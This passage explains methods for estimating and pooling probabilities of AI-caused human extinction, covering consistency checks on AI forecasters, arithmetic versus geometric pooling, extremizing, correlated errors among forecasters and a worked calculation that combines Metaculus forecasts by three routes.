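### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

AI forecasters can answer thousands of related questions on the same day, so their contradictions can't be due to a change of crowd or an outdated forecast. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models with ten checks, including nesting, the Fréchet bounds and total probability. A model failed a check if its contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites and 27% of those on nesting.

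Models with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate. On one measure, contradictions between conditional and joint probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the models' Brier scores. Other checks were much less informative, and for questions drawn from news articles, the correlation for opposites was slightly negative. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts passed the targeted check more often but didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

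Newer models still contradict themselves, some much more than others. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 related events about a share's next daily return. The guaranteed profit from betting against them ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least, although all 15 were similarly accurate (Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216). Adding irrelevant remarks to the question, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the most coherent model less coherent. Asking it about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all its contradictions.

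Training models on the outcomes of forecasting questions can also reduce their contradictions, even when the training doesn't target consistency directly, according to work cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

Yuan and colleagues suspected that repair was discarding useful information, because it adjusts the numbers without using the reasoning behind them. They trained a small language model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions, given both the forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasoning. The revised forecasts had a 9.3% lower Brier score and 82–90% less contradiction. Repairing the numbers alone lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. Telling GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

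The reasoning accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Without it, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A version that read ten forecasts of the same question, instead of forecasts on related ones, was almost as accurate as the full method but removed fewer contradictions, so comparing related questions mainly made the forecasts more consistent. People can examine reasons too, by asking why the Metaculus community's 0.3% and 12.16% are so far apart before adjusting either.

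Coherent forecasts can still be badly wrong. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, and one that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% passes all of them. It is coherent to give AI extinction a zero probability for every deadline, or to be certain it will happen by next year. In the 2022 tournament, the medians of both the superforecasters and the experts obeyed the nesting rule, so no coherence test could show which group was closer to the truth about extinction.

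## Pooling several answers into one

Routes that are free of contradictions can still give different answers. As an invented example, suppose three routes give probabilities of 2%, 6.6% and 31% for extinction from AI before 2050. There are three common ways to combine these figures.

The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, or 13.2%. The median is the middle value, 6.6%. The geometric mean of odds is calculated from the odds, p / (1 − p), which are 0.0204, 0.0707 and 0.449. The cube root of their product is 0.0865, which converts back to a probability of 0.0865 / 1.0865, or 8.0%. Averaging the log odds and converting back to a probability gives the same result.

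A forecaster who trusts some routes more than others can give them more weight. With weights w that add up to 1, the formulas are

weighted arithmetic mean = sum over routes of (w × p)

log odds of the weighted geometric pool = sum over routes of (w × log odds of p)

To find the weighted median, we add up the weights, starting from the lowest answer, and take the answer where the total passes one half.

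| Answers from the three routes | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 6.6%, 31% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| The same, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | 9.6% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.02%, 6.6%, 31% | 12.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| 2%, 6.6%, 90% | 32.9% | 6.6% | 19.0% |

Making the lowest answer a hundred times smaller hardly changes the arithmetic mean, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than three quarters. If one answer is exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others are, so nobody should round a tiny probability down to zero before pooling.

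The choice of pooling method matters just as much with real forecasts. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of those figures is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.7%.

### The case for each rule

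The median is hard to manipulate. Someone who enters 90% as a joke moves it no more than someone who sincerely enters 7%. But it can hide the views of a large minority. If thirty-five people say 1% and nine say 90%, the median is 1%, the geometric mean of odds is 3.9% and the arithmetic mean is 19%. With only three routes, the median is the answer from one of them.

The arithmetic means of forecasters' probabilities for separate causes add up to the mean of their totals. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% from AI and 1% from all other causes, while another says 1% and 10%. Both put the total at 11%. The arithmetic mean gives 5.5% for each cause and 11% for the total. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% for each cause but still 11% for the total, a contradiction that neither forecaster's answers contained. Pooling all three outcomes together (AI, other causes and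 survival) removes the contradiction but lowers the total to 6.6%, although both forecasters said 11%.

Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean is also guaranteed to do better than picking one of the three routes at random, by the same amount whether or not humanity survives. If humanity survives, the mean has a penalty of 0.0174 and the random pick has an expected penalty of 0.0336. If AI causes extinction, the penalties are 0.7534 and 0.7696. The geometric mean of odds has the same guarantee under the logarithmic score. Forecasts of 0.01% and 1% are very different under the logarithmic score but almost the same under the Brier score, so someone who thinks that difference is important has a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

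The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose an accident at an AI company doubles the odds of extinction on every route. The three answers become 3.9%, 12.4% and 47.3%, and their geometric pool is 14.8%. Pooling first and then doubling the odds also gives 14.8%. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 21.2% and pooling first gives 23.3%.

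This argument is weaker than it looks, because evidence can also change how much we should trust each route. The accident was more likely according to the pessimistic route, so that route should gain weight when the accident happens. With this adjustment, the arithmetic mean gives 23.3% in either order.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, raise other objections to the geometric rule. Other pooling rules, including one that uses the harmonic mean, combine evidence just as well in the case people usually cite. The geometric rule also blends people's starting assumptions with their evidence, which is a drawback for someone who wants only the evidence. Using the rule that way also requires people to share so many of their probabilities that they might as well share the evidence itself.

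They also show that the best rule depends on what people report. Suppose one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and another sees 30 heads in a separate 100 tosses. If each reports a full distribution for the coin's bias, the geometric pool is what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. It is centred correctly but uses only half of the evidence. The arithmetic pool is much worse, with one hump near 70% and another near 30%.

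If they report only the chance that the next toss is heads, however, the arithmetic mean is nearly right. Someone who has seen 2 heads in 100 tosses will say about 2%, and someone who has seen 30 in another 100 will say about 30%. Their combined record is 32 heads in 200, or 16%, which is also the arithmetic mean of their answers. The geometric mean of odds is 8.6%. The geometric mean is therefore not always the better way to combine people's evidence. This example doesn't show which mean is better for extinction forecasts, because those don't come from counting past extinctions.

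### Routes that rest on rival assumptions

The choice is much clearer when the routes make different assumptions and only one of them can be true. By the law of total probability, the pooled answer is then the arithmetic mean of the routes' answers, weighted by the probabilities of their assumptions. If the three routes assume slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, the pooled answer is 9.6%. The weighted geometric mean of odds is 5.9%, which is impossible because rapid progress alone contributes 20% × 31% = 6.2%.

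Many disagreements between routes are of this kind. If one route uses a severity ratio of 0.04 and another uses 0.22, the disagreement is about a fact, and the forecaster should weight each ratio by how likely it is to be about right. If both could be wrong, some of the weight belongs on other values. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when pooling people's considered forecasts, because each person has already weighed several assumptions.

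Epoch AI followed this distinction in its 2023 review of forecasts for transformative AI or AGI. Eight staff members weighted five quantitative models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and five judgment-based forecasts by how well calibrated they thought the forecasters were. Epoch pooled the models with a weighted arithmetic mean and the judgments with a weighted geometric mean of odds.

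| Source | Average weight | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors (based on how long AI research has gone on without success) | 0.28 | 11% |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | 0.16 | 8% |
| Rate of major AI discoveries | 0.03 | 8% |
| Simulating a human brain | 0.03 | 25% |
| Pooled by Epoch | | 27% |
| **Judgments** | | |
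| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 60% |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 40% |
| Pooled by Epoch | | 57% |

Epoch warned that the combined model forecast was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. For 2050, however, the weights matter more. Using the rounded figures, the arithmetic mean of the models is 29% (Epoch's 27% comes from fitted curves) and the geometric mean of odds is 24%, while one staff member's weights would give 16% and another's 41%. The pooling method probably matters most for very late dates, because one of the models has a median after the year 3000. For the five judgment-based forecasts, both means give 57% because the forecasts are fairly close together.

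The 27% and 57% are not independent answers, so averaging them as if they were would be a mistake. Epoch treated the models as a starting point and the judgments as opinions that people form after considering such models. Cotra also appears in both groups, and the staff members who gave more weight to Cotra's model tended to give more weight to her personal forecast.

### Tests on Metaculus questions

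Nobody can test the pooling rules on extinction, but Metaculus has many resolved questions on other subjects that can be used to test them. The table shows each rule's average Brier score on 899 yes-or-no questions. Lower scores are better. Recency weighting gives more weight to newer forecasts.

| Rule | No weights | Recency weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
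| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.126 | 0.111 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median, and the three ranked in the same order in an earlier test on 847 questions. But giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every method by more than switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean did. Someone pooling forecasts should therefore probably spend most of their time finding out how old the forecasts are.

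The results may not carry over to extinction. About 36% of the questions resolved Yes, so few of them could have been about events as unlikely as extinction. The Brier score also barely differs between forecasts of 1% and 0.1% for a very unlikely event, and that kind of difference matters most here.

### Extremizing

The last row of the table uses extremizing, which pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%. The usual method multiplies the average log odds by a factor d greater than 1. With d = 1.5, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 78%.

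The best argument for extremizing is that each forecaster may know only part of the evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Any ordinary average of their forecasts is 70%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds (7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3) and reach 93%. If all three people had found the same piece, the right estimate would still be 70%.

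Researchers disagree about how large d should be. Neyman and Roughgarden proposed the square root of 3, about 1.73. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) used that value in *AIA Forecaster* to avoid fitting d to their own test questions. On Metaculus, values near 1.5 did best, but they were identified only in hindsight. A value of 2.5 gave worse logarithmic scores than no extremizing.

Critics also point out that Metaculus users as a group were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards. Extremizing corrects underconfidence, so its success on older questions is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. In one comparison, it made almost no difference over roughly the latest 200 questions. Metaculus forecasts are also public, so forecasters may already have taken into account much of what others know.

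A factor that makes forecasts too extreme can appear to improve them for a long time. If 90% is the right forecast, moving it to 95% improves the Brier score nine times in ten. The tenth case worsens the score by more than the other nine combined improve it, but a short test may not include such a case.

The biggest problem with extremizing forecasts of extinction is that multiplying log odds by d treats 50% as neutral, although hardly anyone would start from a 50% chance of extinction. Suppose three forecasters start at 1%, and each reads a report that triples the odds, so all of them say 2.9%. If they read the same report, the right pooled answer is 2.9%. If they read three independent reports, it is 21%. Extremizing with d = 1.73 gives 0.2%, which is below the 1% they started from, even though every report raised their estimates.

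One remedy is to push away from a chosen baseline b:

pooled log odds = log odds of b + d × (average log odds − log odds of b)

Extremizing away from a baseline gave the best scores of all on the 899 Metaculus questions (0.106 with recency weights) when the baseline was the actual share of Yes answers. But that share was known only afterwards, and extinction questions have no such record. In the example with three routes, extremizing by a factor of 1.73 turns the geometric pool of 8.0% into 1.4% with a baseline of 50%, and into 29% with a baseline of 1%. Not extremizing is safer, because routes to the target question share much of their evidence and nobody knows the right baseline.

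### Double counting

Forecasters read one another's forecasts, so their answers may not be independent. An AI expert may have looked at Metaculus before answering a survey, and a Metaculus user may have read the survey. When several sources repeat the same argument, they can be mistaken for separate evidence.

A standard formula gives the effective number of sources, meaning the number of independent sources that would be as informative:

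effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. Five sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent sources. Each additional source helps less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when the correlation is 0.5.

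Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed in a more general model that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. The loss can be large in practice. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), pooling 28 models of COVID-19 cut the error by 34% relative to a simple baseline, but could have cut it by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated.

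We can't calculate ρ for extinction forecasts because there are no outcomes to check them against. The forecaster has to judge it from what the sources share, such as a Metaculus question or some of the same people. Disagreement between the answers doesn't show that their errors are independent. Three routes that use the same outdated AGI forecast will all have its error, however much their final answers differ. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a paper on crowds of large language models, makes the same distinction between varied estimates and weakly correlated errors.

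Overlap also affects the weights. If the routes that gave 2% and 6.6% both depend on the same Metaculus forecasts, they could count as one route, with weights of 25% each and 50% for the route that gave 31%. The arithmetic mean then rises from 13.2% to about 17.7%, and the geometric mean of odds from 8.0% to 11.6%.

Someone who knows nothing about how much their sources overlap may do best to use only one. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) proved that with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, using one source and ignoring the rest can give the best guaranteed result under the worst possible correlation. That is a very cautious standard. Most forecasters know at least something about where their sources come from, and can use that knowledge to set rough weights.

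### Who has been right about AI

Accuracy on one kind of question may not carry over to another, which weakens the case for giving more weight to accurate forecasters. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress on four benchmarks. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% probability, and experts had given them 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

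A crude weighting in the ratio of 24.6 to 9.7 would give the experts about 72% of the weight. They forecast a 1.1% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2050, and the superforecasters forecast 0.03%.

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.57% | 0.18% |
| 72% for experts | 0.80% | 0.40% |

Four related benchmarks are weak evidence for those weights. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Simple rules, such as assuming no change or extending the current trend, were more accurate than individual forecasters. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so pooling helped more than choosing between the two groups.

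Later forecasts of AI show a similar pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

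The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

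One group's forecasts of AI progress were mostly close. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts for two tests of programming and computer use were also fairly close, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. An older analysis by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users had also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

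There is much less evidence about long-range forecasts; *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few public, scored forecasts cover more than about a year. On both Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record predictions, users tended to overestimate the chance that a question would resolve Yes. If people do the same on extinction questions, the forecasts are too high, but the tendency to underestimate AI progress suggests that they may be too low.

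### Does accuracy about AI carry over to extinction?

Among the tournament's participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate participants didn't clearly see more or less danger than the others, but this doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to extinction forecasts. The Institute also measured accuracy on all the subjects together, so it could have missed a link with accuracy on AI alone.

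Skill at forecasting AI progress may carry over somewhat to forecasting catastrophe. Someone who underestimates how quickly AI improves will probably expect AGI too late, and so give too little probability to an AGI disaster before 2050. But predicting extinction requires more than extending a trend in benchmark scores, because it depends on whether people can control very capable systems and whether anyone would survive a loss of control. The adversarial collaboration showed that people can agree about AI's future abilities and still disagree enormously about the risk.

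One solution is to weight people by their past accuracy only on the parts of a chain that their record covers. A forecaster could give the AI experts extra weight on when AGI will arrive but equal weight on how dangerous it will be. If individual forecasts are available, it is better to keep each person's chain whole, which preserves the correlation between their answers, and to give moderate extra weight to people with good records on AI.

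### Pooling AI forecasters

AI systems are now cheap forecasters and very good at short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, judged that the best ones could not be clearly separated from the best humans. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, points out that superforecasters still led on the benchmark ForecastBench and that the benchmark's longer-range questions had yet to resolve. The blog's author asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI, verified by monitoring data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. The author, who favours such a treaty, suspected that these systems were not reliable on that kind of question.

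Pooling several forecasts from the same AI system helps a little. In tests by Alur and colleagues, a single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.1182, and pooling ten lowered it to about 0.114, whether they used the mean, the median or a trimmed mean. A supervising AI that searched for facts to settle disagreements lowered the score to 0.1125. Extremizing the plain mean lowered it to 0.1076, because the models tended to hedge towards 50%. The largest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, so the result is weak support for extremizing a 2% forecast.

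On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the AI system was less accurate than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111. Combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, improved the score to 0.106. A less accurate source can therefore improve a pool if it makes different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point in its review of the research.

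But different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, three people would count as 2.1. All three models also gave Yes too high a probability on average, and pooling can't remove an error that every source shares.

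These models are old, and newer ones with access to search may make more varied mistakes. But if the correlation between their errors were still 0.77, the four models behind the AIRO dashboard would also count as only about 1.2 independent forecasts. Their median of 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the LEAP experts' figure, would then deserve little more weight than a single forecast.

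Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found even less benefit from repetition. They asked 15 small models to estimate quantities that were hard to look up. A team of thirty copies of one model typically had only 1.7% less error than a single copy, and was equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators. Three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so agreement after discussion is weak evidence that the answer is right. Mixing five different models cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams of identical copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

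Results from other studies differ on how often a pool beats its best member. In a tournament about new business ventures, reported in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), pooling rarely improved on the best single evaluator, and adding weaker evaluators often made the result worse. Pooling worked better in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which covered 70 AI forecasters in 16 overlapping groups. In 11 of those groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model.

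That result overstates how well pooling would work in practice, because Peng and colleagues searched many pairs and identified the winners from the final scores. Only 28% of all pairs did as well as the strongest model when the weights were learned from earlier answers, and only 6% did with a simple average. Pools of four or five models were no more reliable than pools of three. Learned weights helped, but they require hundreds of similar questions that have already been resolved, and there are none about extinction.

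### Why a Metaculus index is not a probability

Metaculus also combines forecasts into indexes for topics too vague for an ordinary question, such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030. Each index runs from −100 to 100. Its author chooses a set of questions, decides whether a Yes on each should raise or lower the index, and weights each by how informative it is. For an early version of the AGI Readiness Index, workshop participants each divided ten points among candidate questions. Of the top eight, the questions on safety laws and a public list of AI incidents tied for the most points.

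The index combines forecasts of different events, using weights that are not probabilities, so it is not a pooled forecast. Suppose a Yes counts as 100 and a No as −100. A question with an 80% chance of Yes then contributes 60, and one with a 40% chance contributes −20. With equal weights, the index is 20. This doesn't mean that the world has a 20% or a 60% chance of being ready, because no event called "ready" has been defined. Adding a question could also change the index, even if every existing forecast stayed the same.

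An index can still show whether forecasters think things are improving, and its questions can be useful sources. To estimate the probability of extinction, the forecaster should take the individual probabilities of the relevant questions and estimate a bridging probability for each.

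## A full calculation, its sensitivity and how to report it

There are three ways to answer the target question using the Metaculus forecasts in the table of sources. Route A takes the question about AI and a population below 5,000 and changes its deadline. Route B multiplies the Ragnarök forecasts, and Route C starts from the arrival date of AGI. The published values were read in late October and November 2025, so the answers apply to that time. A later example shows how to recompute them with newer readings.

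### The three routes

| Input | Route | Value | Published or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | A | 2% | Published |
| Nobody survives, if it does | A | 80% | Assumed |
| Global catastrophe by 2100 | B | 35% | Published |
| AI is the cause | B | 27% | Published |
| The AI catastrophe kills at least 95% | B | 30% | Published |
| Nobody survives that | B | 22% | Published for all causes, assumed for AI |
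| The last death comes before 2050, if it comes before 2100 | A, B | 67% | Calculated from published dates, assumed to fit both routes |

Route A starts from the 2% on lbiii's question:

2% × 0.80 × 0.67 = 1.1%

The 80% is a guess. A few thousand survivors of whatever killed eight billion people would have poor prospects, but some might live past 2050. The 67% comes from the Metaculus question about the date of the last human death. An earlier reading, with a median of March 2046 and an upper quartile of January 2101, gives 69%, so this share has been fairly stable.

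Route B starts from Tamay's question and multiplies all the way down:

35% × 27% × 30% × 22% × 0.67 = 0.42%

Without the date share, this is the 0.6% for 2100 from the earlier chain.

Route C needs a probability for each period in which AGI might arrive. The quartiles on Barnett's question were October 2028, June 2033 and June 2045. If we spread the probability evenly between them, AGI has a 31% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 64% chance of arriving before 2040. The quartiles don't show how the probability is spread after June 2045, so we assume an 80% chance of arrival before 2050. The risks for each period come from Metaculus question 12840, and the fourth column uses the assumed delays from the earlier deadline example.

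| AGI arrives | Probability (calculated) | Existential risk if it does (published) | Share of extinctions in time (assumed) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 31% | 50% | 100% | 15.5% |
| 2030–39 | 33% | 28% | 90% | 8.3% |
| 2040–49 | 16% | 16% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Total, before rounding | 80% | | | 25.4% |

Two more assumptions finish the calculation. Half of the existential risk is a risk of extinction, and AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction before 2050 if AGI doesn't arrive by then:

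25.4% × 0.5 + 20% × 1% = 12.9%

Routes A, B and C give 1.1%, 0.42% and 12.9%. On jzima's question, Metaculus users put the probability of extinction before 2100 from all causes combined at 1%. Route B's estimate is below that figure and Route A's is slightly above it, but Route C's is far too high to be consistent with it.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table replaces each assumed input by a low and a high value and leaves the others at their central values.

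| Route | Assumption | Low, central, high | Answer at low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody survives the fall below 5,000 | 50%, 80%, 100% | 0.67%, 1.3% |
| A | Last death before 2050 | 32%, 67%, 81% | 0.51%, 1.3% |
| B | Nobody survives near-extinction | 10%, 22%, 82% | 0.19%, 1.6% |
| B | Last death before 2050 | 32%, 67%, 81% | 0.20%, 0.51% |
| C | Share of existential risk that is extinction | 10%, 50%, 90% | 2.7%, 23% |
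| C | Extinction comes in the same decade as AGI | 20%, 60%, 100% | 9.0%, 13.9% |
| C | AGI before 2050 | 77%, 80%, 85% | 12.8%, 13.1% |
| C | AI extinction before 2050 without AGI | 0%, 1%, 5% | 12.7%, 13.7% |

Fifty per cent is the highest value consistent with both lbiii's 2% and jzima's 1%. The date share is 32% if the hazard is constant and 81% if it halves every ten years. The 82% comes from the 2020 LessWrong forecaster. The other values are guesses. The slow version of the delay assumes that 20% of extinctions come in the decade when AGI arrives, 30% in each of the next two decades, and the rest later.

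The most important assumption is the share of existential risk that is extinction, which changes Route C's result by 20 percentage points. The largest effect in Route B comes from a similar assumption, the chance that nobody survives an AI near-extinction. Both assumptions concern whether anyone would survive if AI went very badly wrong. Spending several days on that question would improve the answer more than any refinement of AGI dates.

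One published forecast helps test the central value. In Route C, AGI that arrives before 2030 has a 25% chance of causing extinction, and 60% of those extinctions come before the decade ends, so the chance of extinction within about five years of AGI is 15%. The community gave 2% on will_aldred's question. If both crowds had the same kind of AGI in mind, the extinction share would have to be about 7% instead of 50% to match that forecast, and Route C's result would fall to 1.9%. With the slow delays, the share would be 20% and the result 3.7%.

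But the 2% is a median. The mean in an earlier reading was 13.2%, close to Route C's 15%. Route A has the same weakness. Using the 19.1% mean from an earlier reading of lbiii's question would change its result to 10.2%. Much of the gap between the routes may therefore depend on whether a worried minority gets any weight. The choice between median and mean changes Route A's result more than any assumption in the table does.

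### Changing everything at once

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the uncertain inputs together. The forecaster gives each input a distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the calculation, stores the answer and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. Beta distributions suit probabilities because they stay between 0 and 1.

The draws should usually be correlated, because someone who is too pessimistic about one input is likely to be too pessimistic about others. A common method is to draw correlated numbers from bell curves, one per input, and convert each to the value at the same percentile of that input's distribution.

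A simplified version can be done by hand. Each assumed input takes its low value with a probability of 25%, its central value with 50% and its high value with 25%. The probability of AGI before 2050 stays fixed because it hardly affects the result. In Route B, two published inputs also vary. In August 2025, the middle half of forecasts ran from 10% to 60% on Tamay's question, and from 10% to 50% for AI as the cause on Metaculus. "Separate" means that each input varies independently. "Shared" means that they are all low, all central or all high together.

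| Route | All inputs central | Mean, separate | Mean, shared | Mean, half of each | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% | 0.96% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.32%, 1.6% |
| B | 0.42% | 0.63% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.01%, 6.0% |
| C | 12.9% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 12.8% | 1.8%, 26% |

Multiplying Route B's five central values gives 0.42%. Including its high and low values nearly triples the estimate, to 1.2%, because the high values multiply to 6.0% while the low values can't bring the result below zero.

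We should report the mean as the probability, for the same reason that we take the arithmetic mean of estimates from routes with rival assumptions. The spread shows how far the answer could move if we learned more about the inputs. A forecaster who is sure that the risk is 1% and one who thinks it equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should accept the same bets on extinction, but only the second has much reason to pay for research into which figure is right.

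The spread is also too narrow, because a simulation varies only the inputs its builder included. If the chain leaves out a path to extinction, every draw does too. Grossi (2025) makes a related objection to "linear" models of AI risk in *What are the odds?*. He argues that, for someone with no reason to favour any value over another, the way the model's layers relate can make the probability of doom higher than it first seems.

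### A published uncertainty analysis and its critics

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the best-known analysis of this kind, was an entry in a 2022 contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation. Bates asked 42 people from online forums for the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's model. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the odds across the 5,000 results corresponded to a probability of only 1.6%.

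The distribution was very lopsided, with a risk below 3% in about half of the simulated worlds and a risk of 50% or more in about 5% of them. One low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't offset it because no answer can exceed 100%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that finding out which kind of world we live in deserves far more funding.

Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk* first objected to its use of the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean of the same simulations was 9.65%, six times the headline figure. One commenter offered a bet that pays $80 if two coins both land heads and loses $20 otherwise. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds implies a 9% chance, and anyone who believed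 it would turn down a good bet. Bates defended the geometric mean as a reasonable default for pooling people's opinions. That defence would hold for 42 separate forecasts of the final risk, but the simulated worlds are possibilities of which only one can be true.

The other main objection was to the shuffling. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking Aida or Bjorn at random for each step gives an average of 2.6%, because nearly every draw includes several of Aida's low numbers. Bates checked how much this mattered in the survey by keeping each person's six answers together. The arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates thought an error of this size was acceptable when the inputs were uncertain by a factor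 of ten. For someone who wants the probability, though, accepting both objections moves the answer from 1.6% back to 17.3%, close to where it started.

Others doubted the data and the model. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the geometric mean to about 7%, so a few extreme answers had lowered it. In Carlsmith's model, a catastrophe occurs only if every step happens. A model with several alternative paths would probably have produced much higher numbers from the same people. Bates agreed that this needed a separate analysis.

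The critics were right about the 1.6%, but Bates's point about the spread still holds. A homeowner who puts the yearly risk of fire at 10% may have either a sound house with a 1% risk or a badly wired one with a 50% risk. The homeowner would gain more by having the wiring inspected than by arguing about the 10%.

### Pool the routes or report them apart?

With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of the three simulated answers (1.0%, 1.2% and 12.8%) is 5.0%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5%. Neither makes a good headline figure. About 85% of the 5.0% comes from Route C. The average also hides the most useful finding of the exercise, that the answer depends on how often an existential catastrophe would kill everyone and on how much weight the pessimists get. The post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* looked for one dependable number and found that the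 Metaculus forecasts "seem to contradict each other", which an average would have hidden from its readers.

The three routes are also not independent, because Routes A and B use the same date share and all three draw on overlapping groups of Metaculus users. The agreement between A and B, which both give results near 1%, is therefore weak confirmation.

The headline result is therefore "about 1% by two routes and about 13% by the third", with no pooled figure. One objection is that a person choosing between policies needs a single probability. That person should take an arithmetic mean, because the routes rest on rival assumptions, and state the weights. Counting A and B as one route and weighting it equally with C gives 7%. Someone who finds will_aldred's 2% more believable than a 50% extinction share should first change Route C to about 2%. All three routes then nearly agree, so the pooling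 method hardly matters.

### A template for the report

A reader should be able to redo the calculation from what the forecaster publishes. The right-hand column fills in the template for this example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
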